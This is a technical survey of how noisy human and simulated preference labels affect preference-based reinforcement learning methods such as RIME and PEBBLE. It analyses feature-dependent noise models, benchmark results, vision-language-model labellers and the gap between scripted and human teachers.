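Asking the same question twice can help distinguish random errors from stable differences between teachers. A teacher with a random error rate of 10% gives the same answer both times in 82% of cases, and two such teachers who want the same thing also agree 82% of the time. If each teacher repeats their own answers 82% of the time but they agree with each other only 60% of the time, random errors cannot explain the gap, so the teachers must differ in some stable way. That difference could still be a bias rather than a difference in what they want, since a Myopic teacher also gives the same answer every time.

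To go further, the experimenters need evidence from outside the comparisons. Hosseini and colleagues propose using external anchors to determine the sign of the reward. These could be a few pairs with an undisputed answer, such as a walking robot and a fallen one. Such pairs would expose a teacher who had confused the keys, but not a short-sighted teacher, who also prefers walking to falling. To detect short-sightedness, someone would have to show the teacher the whole clip again and ask why the teacher made that choice.

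## Errors that depend on what the teacher sees

Random flips are equally likely on easy and hard comparisons. A person is more likely to make a mistake when the clips are confusing, for example when two walks look the same or a goalpost hides the ball. Yuxuan Li, Harshith Reddy Kethireddy and Srijita Das tested RIME with simulated teachers of this kind in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). At the same error rate, some of these teachers cut RIME's return almost to zero, while others did less damage than random flips. The damage seems to depend largely on whether the errors fall on pairs that the reward model already ranks with confidence.

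### A teacher described by its errors

The error function $N(\sigma^0, \sigma^1)$ gives the probability that a teacher reverses the correct answer. If the oracle teacher prefers $\sigma^0$ with probability $T_o(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1)$, the less reliable teacher prefers it with probability

$$T_n(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) = T_o(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1)\,\bigl(1-N(\sigma^0,\sigma^1)\bigr) + T_o(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0)\,N(\sigma^0,\sigma^1).$$

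The first term covers correct answers in favour of $\sigma^0$, and the second covers reversed answers that should have favoured $\sigma^1$. In the experiments, the oracle always picks the clip with the higher true reward, so the teacher is wrong with probability $N$. For feature-dependent noise, $N$ varies with the states and actions in the two clips, or with something computed from them. Li, Kethireddy and Das also assume that $N$ is symmetric, so the order of the clips does not affect it.

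The 2026 paper describes feature-dependent noise as probably new to PbRL, but B-Pref's Stoc and Myopic teachers already fit its definition. *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) added another such teacher, which answers at random when the clips come from two attempts with nearly equal returns. The 2026 experiments cover a wider range of features and compare the noise based on each with uniformly random flips at the same error rate.

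### Which pairs the teachers get wrong

People have trouble ranking clips that look alike. Li, Kethireddy and Das model this with an error probability that grows as the distance between the clips shrinks, for instance

$$N(\sigma^0,\sigma^1) = \min\left(1,\ \frac{1}{\lVert \sigma^0 - \sigma^1 \rVert^2}\right).$$

Under this formula, the teacher errs on 1% of pairs that are 10 units apart, 11% of those 3 units apart, and all of those within 1 unit. The raw distance compares the two clips number by number, so it only roughly reflects what an observer sees. For example, two walkers with the same gait but half a stride out of step differ at almost every moment, though a person would call them alike.

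Another version uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress its input into a short vector and reconstruct the input from it. The program measures the distance between the two clips' vectors. For Cheetah, the VAE compresses each clip's 1,150 numbers, 23 for each of 50 time steps, into 128. It learned from clips of an earlier training run.

Violent movement can also mislead an observer, because large torques at the joints make a robot look unstable. Let $\Delta$ be the average size of the torques in $\sigma^0$ minus the average size in $\sigma^1$. The error probability is

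$$N(\sigma^0,\sigma^1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,\ln(1+|\Delta|)\,\mathrm{sgn}(\Delta)}},$$

where $\mathrm{sgn}(\Delta)$ is 1 or −1 depending on the sign of $\Delta$, and $\beta$ is 1 in the experiments. If $\Delta = 1$, the teacher errs 67% of the time. Swapping the two clips changes $\Delta$ to −1 and the error probability to 33%. The two values always add up to 100%, so the formula appears to break the paper's own symmetry assumption for every pair with unequal torques.

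If the clips are in random order, the formula would also give an average error rate of 50%, whatever the torques. The experiments used rates of 10% to 40%, so the program presumably ranked the pairs by their difference in torque and reversed the labels at the top of the list. For the robot arm, the feature was the gripper's movement.

Margin noise represents the difficulty of choosing between two clips of nearly equal value. Write $\hat d$ for the difference between the reward model's summed rewards for the clips. Then

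$$N(\sigma^0,\sigma^1) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |\hat d| < t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and the program sets $t$ to produce the error rate it needs. At 30%, the teacher reverses the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest predicted gaps and answers the rest correctly.

The gap $\hat d$ comes from the learner's reward model, which no human teacher can see and which changes with every labelling session. Early in training, the model may predict equal rewards for a walker that strides and one that falls over. The margin teacher would then get an obvious comparison wrong, whereas Stoc, whose errors depend on the true rewards, almost never would. Margin noise is therefore more useful as a stress test than as a model of a human teacher.

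The margin teacher also does worse than guessing. People who cannot tell two clips apart will guess and be right half the time, so $N$ should not rise above 0.5. The margin teacher reverses the answer every time, which would require knowing the right one. The distance formula does the same for very similar clips.

Hybrid noise targets pairs that are confusing for both the teacher and the reward model. Each pair receives the score

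$$\alpha\, s_{\text{feature}} + (1-\alpha)\, s_{\text{margin}},$$

and the teacher errs on the pairs with the highest scores. The first part measures similarity or torque, and the second is higher when the predicted gap is smaller. For the two similarity hybrids, $\alpha$ was 0.5. For the torque hybrid, Li, Kethireddy and Das tried several values and chose between 0.1 and 0.9 for each task and error rate. They call these values optimal without defining the term. If they chose the most harmful ones, the comparison exaggerates how much worse this hybrid is than uniform noise, which had nothing to tune.

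### RIME's scores with these teachers

The tests used Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped from the DeepMind Control Suite and Button Press, Sweep Into and Hammer from Meta-World. The error rates were 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, with five runs for each condition. The table gives RIME's average returns for some of these conditions. It uses returns for Button Press too, although earlier tests used success rates.

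| Noise | Walker, 30% | Cheetah, 40% | Quadruped, 30% | Button Press, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 363 | 309 | 313 | 1,238 |
| Raw distance | 517 | 270 | 214 | 548 |
| VAE distance | 663 | 212 | 230 | – |
| Torque or gripper movement | 625 | 114 | 216 | 2,907 |
| Margin | 498 | 2 | 195 | 68 |
| Raw distance + margin | 369 | 0.04 | 156 | 362 |
| VAE distance + margin | 267 | 251 | 150 | – |
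| Torque + margin | 338 | 79 | 130 | – |

On Cheetah at a 40% error rate, RIME reached a return of 309 with uniform flips, 2 with margin noise and almost 0 with the raw-distance hybrid. A cheetah can earn so little only by standing still or moving backwards, and the standard deviation of 0.08 means that it did so in all five runs. On Walker at a 30% error rate, RIME did much better with VAE-distance errors than with uniform flips, but adding the margin score reduced its return from 663 to 267.

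Li, Kethireddy and Das also designed a teacher to make errors that RIME's filter would miss. These errors usually hurt RIME's performance more than uniform noise did, except on Walker. They compared eight kinds of structured noise, including this one, with uniform noise at four error rates. RIME's average was lower with the structured noise in 30 of 32 comparisons on Cheetah, 24 on Quadruped and 11 on Walker. On the robot arm, where they tested five kinds, it was lower in about four-fifths of the comparisons. One of the three hybrids produced the lowest average in 10 of the 12 combinations of locomotion task and error rate.

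### Why it matters where the errors fall

Training on a label that favours $\sigma^1$ changes the reward model's weights $\theta$ in proportion to

$$(1-p)\left[\nabla_\theta \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t) - \nabla_\theta \sum_t \hat r(s^0_t,a^0_t)\right],$$

where $p$ is the chance that the model gave to that label. The bracket measures how differently a change in the weights would affect the two sums. If the clips are nearly identical, any such change raises or lowers both sums by about the same amount, so the bracket is close to zero and the wrong label barely alters the model. Even if the model does learn the wrong order, the agent loses little by choosing the slightly worse of two similar movements.

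Concentrating the errors on similar pairs also keeps the other labels correct. Suppose a teacher guesses when two clips look alike and is otherwise always right. Half of its guesses are wrong on average, so an error rate of $\varepsilon$ means that it guessed on a share $2\varepsilon$ of the pairs and labeled the remaining $1-2\varepsilon$ correctly. With uniform flips, a set of labels is equivalent to an error-free set only $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as large. At a 40% error rate, 100 labels from the guessing teacher include 20 correct labels on clear pairs, while 100 labels with uniform flips are equivalent to only 4 error-free ones.

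This protection fails when small differences between clips matter a lot to the task. Raw-distance errors did less harm than uniform flips at three of four error rates on Walker, but more harm at all four on Quadruped and in 10 of 12 comparisons on the robot arm. On Hammer, with 10% of labels wrong, RIME's return was 1,378 with raw-distance errors and 4,058 with uniform ones. A clip in which the hammer strikes the screw may be very close, by raw distance, to one in which it just misses.

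Margin errors are hard for RIME because its filter detects wrong labels by how much they contradict the model's prediction. If the model gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, the correct and wrong labels both have a divergence of 0.69, so the filter cannot distinguish them. At RIME's final threshold on Walker, it would keep either label. Training on the wrong one makes the model favor the wrong clip, so later correct labels on similar pairs contradict its predictions more. The margin teacher also reverses every label within the margin, leaving no correct labels there to outnumber the wrong ones, as there would be with uniform flips.

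Cao and colleagues point out that a teacher like Mistake produces labels that fit no reward function. RIME relies on this to detect errors, so errors that fit a plausible but wrong reward are harder for it to detect.

Errors that depend on large differences in gripper movement seem to have the opposite effect to errors that depend on small margins. On Button Press at 40%, RIME's return was 2,907 with movement errors and 1,238 with uniform ones, and on Hammer it was 2,755 against 972. PEBBLE, which has no filter, showed no consistent gain, with 252 against 237 on Button Press and 396 against 468 on Hammer. RIME's additions to PEBBLE must therefore be what makes movement errors less harmful than uniform ones. Li, Kethireddy and Das suggest that RIME can recognise large torques as a sign of a wrong label, but its filter has no access to torques and measures only how far a label departs from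 the model's prediction. A more likely reason is that clips with very different movements also tend to differ in reward, so the model ranks them confidently and a reversed label departs further from its prediction.

On Cheetah, torque errors hurt both RIME and PEBBLE at a 40% error rate. Running fast takes large torques, so reversing the labels on high-torque pairs may teach the model a simple, consistent rule that vigorous movement is bad.

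RIME's additions may also explain its collapse on Cheetah. At 40%, PEBBLE reached 188 with margin noise and 280 with the raw-distance hybrid, while RIME scored 2 and 0. After RIME's warm start, the reward model may give running backwards as much reward as running forwards. The predicted gap between the two would then be small, so the margin teacher would reverse exactly the labels that could separate them. Nobody has tested this explanation. The comparison is also imperfect, because the labels the margin teacher reverses depend on each learner's own reward model.

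### The methods without a filter

Li, Kethireddy and Das also tested PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF. They say that RIME was not consistently the best method in 94% of cases on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. In their tables of final returns, which cover 32 combinations of noise type and error rate on each task, another method had a higher average than RIME in 26 combinations on Cheetah (81%), 16 on Walker (50%) and 9 on Quadruped (28%). The paper's percentages are higher, perhaps because they use another criterion, such as performance throughout training.

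Even the corrected figures understate how well RIME did, because it was compared with three other methods. Four equally good methods would each miss first place 75% of the time, and RIME missed it more often than that only on Cheetah. Compared directly with PEBBLE, RIME had the higher average in 13 of 32 cases on Cheetah, 21 of 32 on Walker, 28 of 32 on Quadruped and 51 of 60 on the robot arm. Structured errors reduced RIME's advantage on many tasks, but outside Cheetah they seldom made a method without a filter the better choice.

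SURF often did worst, and Li, Kethireddy and Das suspect that its pseudo-labels amplified the teacher's errors. RUNE had the highest average in half of the Cheetah cases. Cheng and colleagues had found RUNE well behind PEBBLE on Walker and Cheetah. In the new runs, over uniform error rates of 10% to 30%, RUNE was only 24 points behind PEBBLE on Walker and was 19 points ahead on Cheetah, so its exploration bonus probably did not cause the earlier gap.

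### Qwen as the teacher

A simulated teacher's formula determines where it makes mistakes. Li, Kethireddy and Das studied where vision-language models make them, using the 7, 32 and 72 billion parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 VL. The models compared pairs of images by the two-stage method of *RL-VLM-F*. The tasks were CartPole, in which a cart has to keep a pole upright, and Meta-World's Soccer, in which the arm pushes a ball into a goal. For comparison, they also trained agents with uniform flips at each model's error rate.

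| Task and model | Wrong labels | Return with Qwen's labels | Return with uniform flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 7B | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole, 32B | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole, 72B | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer, 7B | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer, 32B | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer, 72B | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

On CartPole, the smallest model mislabeled almost half the pairs, but the agent still learned far more from its labels than from randomly flipped ones. Li, Kethireddy and Das found that most of the model's errors were on pairs of similar images, such as a pole leaning slightly left and one leaning about as far to the right. If its labels were random on all such pairs and correct on the rest, an error rate of 45.8% would mean that 84 of every 1,000 labels were correct labels on clear pairs. With uniform flips at the same rate, 1,000 labels would be worth only 7 error-free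 ones.

The two larger models had only one run each, and on CartPole they did worse than uniform flips at the same error rates. These results neither support nor rule out a general advantage for Qwen's kind of error. The paper reports that the smallest model led to faster learning than the larger ones, but final returns increased with model size. It supports its claim about similar images with examples of wrong answers, but doesn't measure how the error rate changes with similarity.

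All the agents failed at Soccer, whether the wrong labels came from Qwen or from random flips. In one Soccer comparison, the ball was already in the goal, but Qwen described it as out of view and preferred the other image. This mistake is much more serious than confusing two similar pole angles because it penalises success. The paper's introduction gives a barely visible ball as an example of feature-dependent noise, but none of the formulas for the simulated teachers directly represents a teacher missing a small but important detail.

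### The missing points on Walker

With uniform flips on Walker, RIME fell short of the scores that Cheng and colleagues reported, and the difference grows with the error rate:

| Uniform error rate on Walker | RIME, original runs | RIME, 2026 runs | PEBBLE, 2026 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 909 | 848 | 864 |
| 20% | 894 | 633 | 563 |
| 30% | 741 | 363 | 535 |
| 40% | 498 | 120 | 127 |

The original result at 10% used 500 labels, and all the others used 1,000. At 30%, the difference between the two RIME scores is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In the 2026 runs, RIME had no consistent advantage over PEBBLE on Walker at any uniform error rate, as if its filter and warm start had no effect.

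The published settings do not explain this. Both groups list 9,000 steps of exploration, a learning rate of 0.0005, and a labelling session every 20,000 steps. The 2026 settings also match the original budget of 1,000 labels in batches of 100. One sentence in the 2026 paper describes the 1,000 labels as the number for every learning step, but the larger total this implies should have raised the score.

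The two studies could also differ in how they chose pairs and how they set RIME's filter. Cheng and colleagues used disagreement sampling, whereas Li, Kethireddy and Das list four ways of choosing pairs without saying which one they used. Li, Kethireddy and Das also do not list the filter's constants. RIME is sensitive to its filter settings on Walker, so a poorly adjusted filter could produce a score of 363. A general failure of the code would not explain that score, because RIME scored 313 on Quadruped at 30%, close to the original 301.

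On Walker, VAE-distance noise looks easier than uniform noise because its score of 663 is higher than the 363 RIME reached under uniform noise in this replication, but it is lower than RIME's original 741. If RIME had reproduced its original score, every kind of structured noise tested at 30% would have looked harder than uniform noise. A faulty setup might have lowered the structured scores too, so comparing the two groups' numbers cannot show which kind of noise is harder. The robot-arm results with gripper movement are better evidence that structure can make errors less harmful, because they do not depend on Walker.

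Returns also varied widely between runs, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. A higher error rate should not help the agent, yet PEBBLE's return on Cheetah rose from 556 to 661 when the error rate of the VAE hybrid rose from 10% to 20%. RIME's return on Sweep Into was also higher with 30% movement errors (3,897) than with 10% (2,388). With uniform flips at 30% on that task, the standard deviation of RIME's return was larger than its average. On Walker at 30%, the 96-point difference between uniform noise and the VAE hybrid could easily be chance, while the 396-point difference between VAE distance and the VAE hybrid probably is not. The collapse on Cheetah is the clearest result, because the difference is more than 300 points and the failed runs varied very little.

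### Methods for errors on confusing pairs

If researchers knew which pairs a teacher tends to mislabel, they could have the learner give those labels less weight. Li, Kethireddy and Das did this on Walker by having RIME ignore the labels on the most similar pairs. In one version, they used the error rate to set how many labels to ignore. In the other, RIME ignored half of its labels without using the error rate, which also helped at error rates of 30% and 40%. Both versions relied on knowing that similarity caused the errors, which nobody would normally know about a new teacher.

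The learner can also avoid asking confusing questions. Mu and colleagues prove, under simplified assumptions about the reward models' errors, that disagreement sampling favours pairs with similar true rewards. Their method, S-EPOA, first teaches the agent a set of distinct movements, called skills, and estimates the return of each. It then chooses pairs with a high value of

$$(1 + |R_0 - R_1|)\,(1 + V),$$

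where $R_0$ and $R_1$ are the estimated returns of the two skills and $V$ is the disagreement among the reward models. Both the difference in returns and the disagreement run from 0 to 1. A pair with a difference of 0.7 and a disagreement of 0.5 scores 2.55, while one with equal returns and the greatest possible disagreement scores only 2. The method therefore gives up some information in return for an easier question.

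S-EPOA beat RIME and the other methods on most of the locomotion tasks when the teacher guessed on close pairs. The teacher guessed when two returns differed by less than a set fraction of the agent's average return, and half of its guesses were right. The "error rates" of 0.1 to 0.3 are values of that fraction, so they are not comparable with the error rates in other tests.

*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to recorded behaviour. It trains an encoder to place clips close together if the teacher found them hard to compare and far apart if the choice was clear, then favours pairs that are far apart. With the teacher declining to answer at the lower of two rates, the method succeeded 68% of the time on Sweep Into, compared with 61% for the next best method. The simulated teacher declined to compare similar clips instead of labelling them wrongly, so the results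 do not show how well the method copes with errors.

Recent methods have mostly addressed related problems. *PrefMoE* is for annotators who disagree with one another. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) starts with labels from a model that matches images to text, then sends selected pairs to an oracle, so it still needs a reliable teacher for the difficult cases. For simulated robots, no method published in 2026 appears to estimate how a teacher's error probability depends on the two clips being compared.

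*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models label errors in preference data for language models. It assumes that each true preference follows the Bradley–Terry model and may then be flipped, with a probability that depends on the two responses. Training estimates this probability along with the preferences. The same approach could in principle learn $N(\sigma^0,\sigma^1)$ from a robot's clips, but a budget of 1,000 labels would provide little data for this. On pairs where the teacher is wrong more often than right, as the margin teacher is on close pairs, the learner could detect the errors only if the labels conflicted with what it had learned from clearer comparisons.

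## Human teachers compared with simulated ones

A simulated teacher makes only the errors programmed into it. Researchers build robust methods for human teachers, so the value of these methods depends on whether success with simulated teachers predicts success with people. Cheng and colleagues tested this for RIME in a trial with five students.

### Five students and a backflip

The students came from unrelated fields and knew nothing about robotics. Cheng and colleagues told them only that the aim was to train Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips. Each student trained two agents at the same time, one with RIME and one with PEBBLE. When both programs had paused for answers, the researchers shuffled the pairs of clips from both together, so the student could not tell which agent a pair came from. Each answer went back to the agent that had produced the clips. The researchers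 never mixed labels from different students.

Each agent learned from 100 comparisons, in sessions of 10. Cheng and colleagues found that nearly 40% of the students' answers contradicted a backflip reward that experts had written by hand. RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly beat PEBBLE.

The earlier tests with simulated teachers gave no reason to expect this result. When 40% of labels were flipped at random, RIME's return on Cheetah was only 247 with 1,000 labels, which Cheng and colleagues count as a failure. At that rate of random flips, 100 labels are worth only about 4 error-free ones, and 4 labels are very unlikely to teach a robot a backflip. The students' labels therefore probably contained more information than randomly flipped labels would have.

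One possible reason is that the students erred mostly on close pairs and were reliable on clear ones. The students may also have had a sound idea of a backflip that differed from the experts' formula, in which case some of the 40% were not mistakes.

RIME's warm start may have helped too. A hopper that turns upside down reaches unusual states, so a reward model trained on novelty may favour flipping before it receives any labels. The trial did not include a run with random labels, which would show how much of the backflip came from novelty.

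The students may have made some of their mistakes because they were rushing. Each spent about five minutes labelling, excluding waiting time. If that time covered both agents, each student gave 200 answers at about 1.5 seconds each, at least twice as fast as Christiano and colleagues' contractors.

A trial with five people can reveal a large difference between two methods. If RIME and PEBBLE were equally good, RIME would come out ahead with all five students only 3% of the time. Each student trained both agents without knowing which was which, so neither favouritism nor differences between students can explain RIME's lead. But the trial is too small to show which kinds of error are common, and a backflip is easy to recognise. This trial also provides little evidence about tasks that need many more labels, such as Hammer.

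### When most labels contradict the reward

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports even higher disagreement between human labels and the true reward. The labels cover two sets of recordings from Adroit, a group of tasks for a simulated robot hand, and in both sets the hand manipulates a pen. The labels contradicted the true reward on 60% of pairs in pen-human and 55% in pen-cloned.

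Careless answers alone cannot explain these figures. A teacher who ignores the clips and answers by coin toss contradicts the reward about half the time, and one who sometimes pays attention should contradict it less often. Coin tosses would reach 55% disagreement by luck in about one in five samples of 100 labels, but almost never in samples of 2,000.

How ties are counted also matters. If 20% of the pen-human answers were ties and each was counted as a contradiction, exactly half of the remaining answers would contradict the reward. For pen-cloned, the same would be true if 10% of the answers were ties.

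If neither luck nor ties explain the excess, something consistently pushed the answers against the reward. People may have misread the scene in the same way each time, perhaps because the camera angle hid the pen's position. Or the written reward may poorly reflect what they were judging. Suppose the formula adds a large bonus for every moment the pen is close to its target, but the viewer prefers a smooth, controlled turn. A clip in which the hand fumbles the pen into place would then get the higher reward, but the viewer would choose the other clip.

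Yang and colleagues treat the disagreement as noise. To measure the effect of noise, they flipped labels at random on four Quadruped tasks. As the share of flipped labels approached 50%, all the preference-based methods scored lower, and their own method, FB-PbRL, led DPPO by less. They conclude that label quality is the main limit on FB-PbRL's performance with the pen.

The pen results do not fit that conclusion well:

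| Recordings | Labels that contradict the reward | DPPO | LiRE | FB-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen-human | 60% | 76 | 5 | 70 |
| Pen-cloned | 55% | 75 | 14 | 89 |

Random flips at a rate of 55% would teach a reward model a weak preference for the worse clips, and an agent that maximised this reward should do badly. Yet FB-PbRL scored 89, probably with help from the recordings. Offline learning algorithms tend to stay close to recorded behaviour, so an agent can do well even with a wrong reward if the recordings are good. Researchers call this effect "survival instinct", and Yang and colleagues cite it as their reason for running most of their tests on other data. For the pen, they also added a component that imitates the recorded actions.

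The high scores therefore do not show that the labels were good. The Quadruped test does not show that they were bad either, because it used random errors, which cannot explain disagreement above 50%. LiRE ranks clips in lists, and Yang and colleagues say it scored low because it needs the same clips to appear in several comparisons.

### What an "error rate" measures

A mismatch between a person's label and a written reward can arise in two ways. The person may slip, giving an answer that contradicts their own standard, or the person's standard may differ from the formula. Let $e$ be the share of answers that are slips and $m$ the share of pairs on which the two standards differ. If slips are equally likely on all pairs, the measured disagreement is

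$$D = m(1-e) + (1-m)e = m + e - 2me.$$

The first term covers only honest answers on pairs where the standards differ, because a slip on such a pair matches the formula. The second term covers slips on pairs where the standards agree.

The students' 40% disagreement with the experts fits many combinations of slips and differing standards. The students could have shared the experts' standard and slipped 40% of the time, or never slipped and used a standard that differed on 40% of pairs. A slip rate of 30% and standards that differ on 25% of pairs would also give 40%. The formula narrows the possibilities more for pen-human. If people slip less than half the time, a measured disagreement of 60% means the two standards differ on at least 60% of pairs. Any random slips raise that minimum, to 67% at a slip rate of 20%.

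Expert labels support the idea that human and scripted teachers apply different standards. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) labelled the clips themselves because they knew robotics and the tasks, and they expected crowd workers to be less reliable. They compared their answers with those of an error-free scripted teacher and describe the disagreement as quite high on all tasks. In one example, which showed a four-legged robot walking through a maze, the person took the robot's direction into account, but the scripted teacher did not and preferred the wrong clip. An error rate measured against the scripted teacher would count the person's correct answer as a mistake.

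*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) reverses the usual test and judges the reward by the person's labels. Write $y = 1$ if the person prefers the first clip and $y = -1$ if the person prefers the second, and let $\Delta G$ be the first clip's discounted reward minus the second's. The reward agrees with the person on that pair if

$$y \cdot \Delta G > 0.$$

Under this definition, a contradiction on a pair counts against the formula. The paper still allows for human slips by treating the observed labels as a corrupted version of the person's true preferences. Anyone applying the test to real labels therefore has the same difficulty telling a slip from a genuine preference.

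When a filter such as RIME's removes slips, it helps the agent learn what the person wants. But if the person has a consistent standard that differs from the written reward, the labels that contradict that reward are correct, and removing them takes away what the person was trying to teach. The scores would not show this damage, because researchers usually score the agent by the same written reward. An agent that learned the person's standard perfectly could therefore receive a low score.

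If several people contradict the formula in the same way, independent slips are unlikely to explain it. *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (2023) compared five labellers on robot-hand tasks. Most of their average ratings of groups of policies matched the overall ratings, with some disagreement between individuals. This shows that people can share a standard for hand movements, but not how often two people would give the same answer to the same question, because the labellers saw different random pairs.

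*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used error-free simulated labels in its main experiments, then tried human labels that Yuan and colleagues had collected from a crowd for the Uni-RLHF project. The paper suggests that these human labels may contain several distinct patterns of preference, which methods designed for a single annotator may be unable to capture.

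### Which simulated faults people show

*Preference Transformer* contains indirect evidence about two of B-Pref's faults, myopia (judging a clip mainly by its end) and skipping. Kim, Park and colleagues trained a reward model that learned from human labels how much weight to give each moment of a clip. In the maze, the weights rose sharply at important events, such as when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over. If these weights reflect what people noticed, their attention depended on the events themselves and not only on how recent they were. A person could then look myopic on clips that end with a fall but not on others. However, the weights come from a network fitted to the researchers' own labels and do not measure attention directly.

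Skipping has a closer human match. When Kim, Park and colleagues compared finished agents by eye, they skipped pairs in which both agents had failed equally, and B-Pref's Skip teacher also skips pairs of failures. But they adopted this rule to make their comparison meaningful, so it does not show how often annotators would skip without such a rule.

Human label sets often include ties, which makes the Equal teacher plausible too, though it doesn't support the teacher's exact threshold. How often people slip is harder to establish. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance of a random answer, and the students' 40% figure mixes slips with differences in standard.

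### Whether a method's success carries over

RIME beat PEBBLE with the students, as it had with most simulated teachers. *Preference Transformer* also did well with both human and scripted teachers, but the methods it was compared with did not. With human labels on recordings from the hopper's training, a standard reward model like PEBBLE's led to a score of 12, compared with 85 for Preference Transformer and 83 for the true reward. On some of the easier locomotion tasks, the other methods did better with the scripted teacher than with people, so tests with the scripted teacher alone would have made them look more capable than they were.

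A method can also do worse with an error-free simulated teacher than with human teachers. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), which introduced DPPO, tested three methods with both kinds of teacher. DPPO and one version of Preference Transformer scored about the same with each. Another version of Preference Transformer, which used a different offline learning algorithm, did much worse with scripted labels that always followed the true reward than with human labels.

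FB-PbRL beat DPPO on all 16 simulated-teacher tasks in Yang and colleagues' comparison, but on pen-human, with human labels, DPPO scored 76 and FB-PbRL 70. This is weak evidence that human labels reverse the ranking, because the gap is small compared with the variation between runs and the task changed along with the teacher. These studies suggest that a method that succeeds with simulated teachers is more likely to succeed with people, but that its simulated results do not predict how well it will do. Each new method's inventors ran these tests themselves, which may make success appear to carry over more reliably than it does.

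### The case for simulated teachers

Many of the findings about wrong labels would have been practically impossible to obtain from people. In the main comparison of RIME with four other methods, programs answered about 19 million questions. One person taking three seconds per question would need 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. Researchers also could not get a person to err on exactly 20% of pairs.

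A simulated teacher also lets researchers find the causes of a result. Because the teacher's error rate was the same in every test, Cheng and colleagues could show that RIME's warm start and filter achieved far more together than separately on Walker. The student trial cannot show whether the warm start or the filter produced the backflip. Similarly, when two laboratories got very different scores for RIME on Walker, the teacher could not have been the cause, because both had used the same rule for flipping labels. If they had used different students instead, it would have been impossible to rule out the teachers as the cause.

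Experimenters who use a simulated teacher also know which labels are wrong, so Huang and colleagues could measure the accuracy of TREND's selection. With human teachers, they could have measured only agreement with a formula.

Simulated teachers have these advantages even if they do not resemble people. Tests with the Mistake teacher show how a network memorises random errors, and tests with the margin teacher show that RIME's filter misses errors on pairs where the model's prediction is uncertain. Either weakness could appear with any teacher who makes the same kind of error. Cheng and colleagues add that a method that works with several different simulated teachers is more likely to work with a real one, although they also call for noise models that are closer to human errors.

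### The case against them

Lee and colleagues based B-Pref's faults on plausible generalizations about people, such as that a viewer may remember the end of a clip best, rather than fitting them to human labels. Each fault is a single change to a formula, which makes it easy to program, but real errors may occur together. In one session, a tired viewer might watch only the end of a clip, guess on close pairs and press the wrong key more often. Testing each fault separately does not show how a method copes with the combination.

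The simulated teachers' faults also stay the same throughout training. Although the thresholds for Skip and Equal rise as the agent improves, the Mistake teacher is as likely to err on the first question as on the last. People learn what to look for, get tired and change their standards. Someone teaching a backflip might at first prefer any hopper that leans backwards, and later reject the same movement because it doesn't complete the turn. The early labels would then contradict the later ones, even though each was sensible at the time. A filter that compares old labels with the current model might remove the early ones as errors, but the B-Pref tests cannot show whether this would help or harm.

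A more fundamental objection is that every B-Pref teacher starts from a reward formula that the experimenters treat as correct, and departs from it only through a fault. People use PbRL because such formulas are often wrong or missing. For example, the benchmark's own reward produced a walker that hopped on one leg, and a simulated teacher that followed that reward would have favored the hopping. Adding more kinds of error to the teacher would not solve this, because a method could pass every such test and still fail to learn what a person wants when no formula describes it.

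The cost of human labels is also a weaker reason to use simulated teachers when methods need fewer labels. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) use a video model to extend the labels from only 10 pairs to thousands of others. Their main benchmark tests still use a scripted teacher, although a person could label 10 pairs in under a minute.

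RIME's trial took about 100 minutes of the students' time in total. Asking each student to judge 10 pairs again would have added only a few minutes and helped to separate random slips from differences in standard. If slips caused all of the 40% disagreement, the students would have repeated their own answers only 52% of the time, far less often than people with a different but stable standard. The repeats would need to come in a later session so that the students did not just remember their first answers.
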